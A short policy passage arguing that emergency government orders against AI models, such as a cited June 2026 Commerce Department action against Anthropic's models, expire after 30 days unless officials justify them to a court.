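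Emergency powers need their own limit because they are the easiest to abuse. A law could let officials act as fast as the Commerce Department did against Anthropic's models in June 2026. Each order would expire after 30 days unless officials gave a court their evidence and published as much of their reasoning as security allowed.
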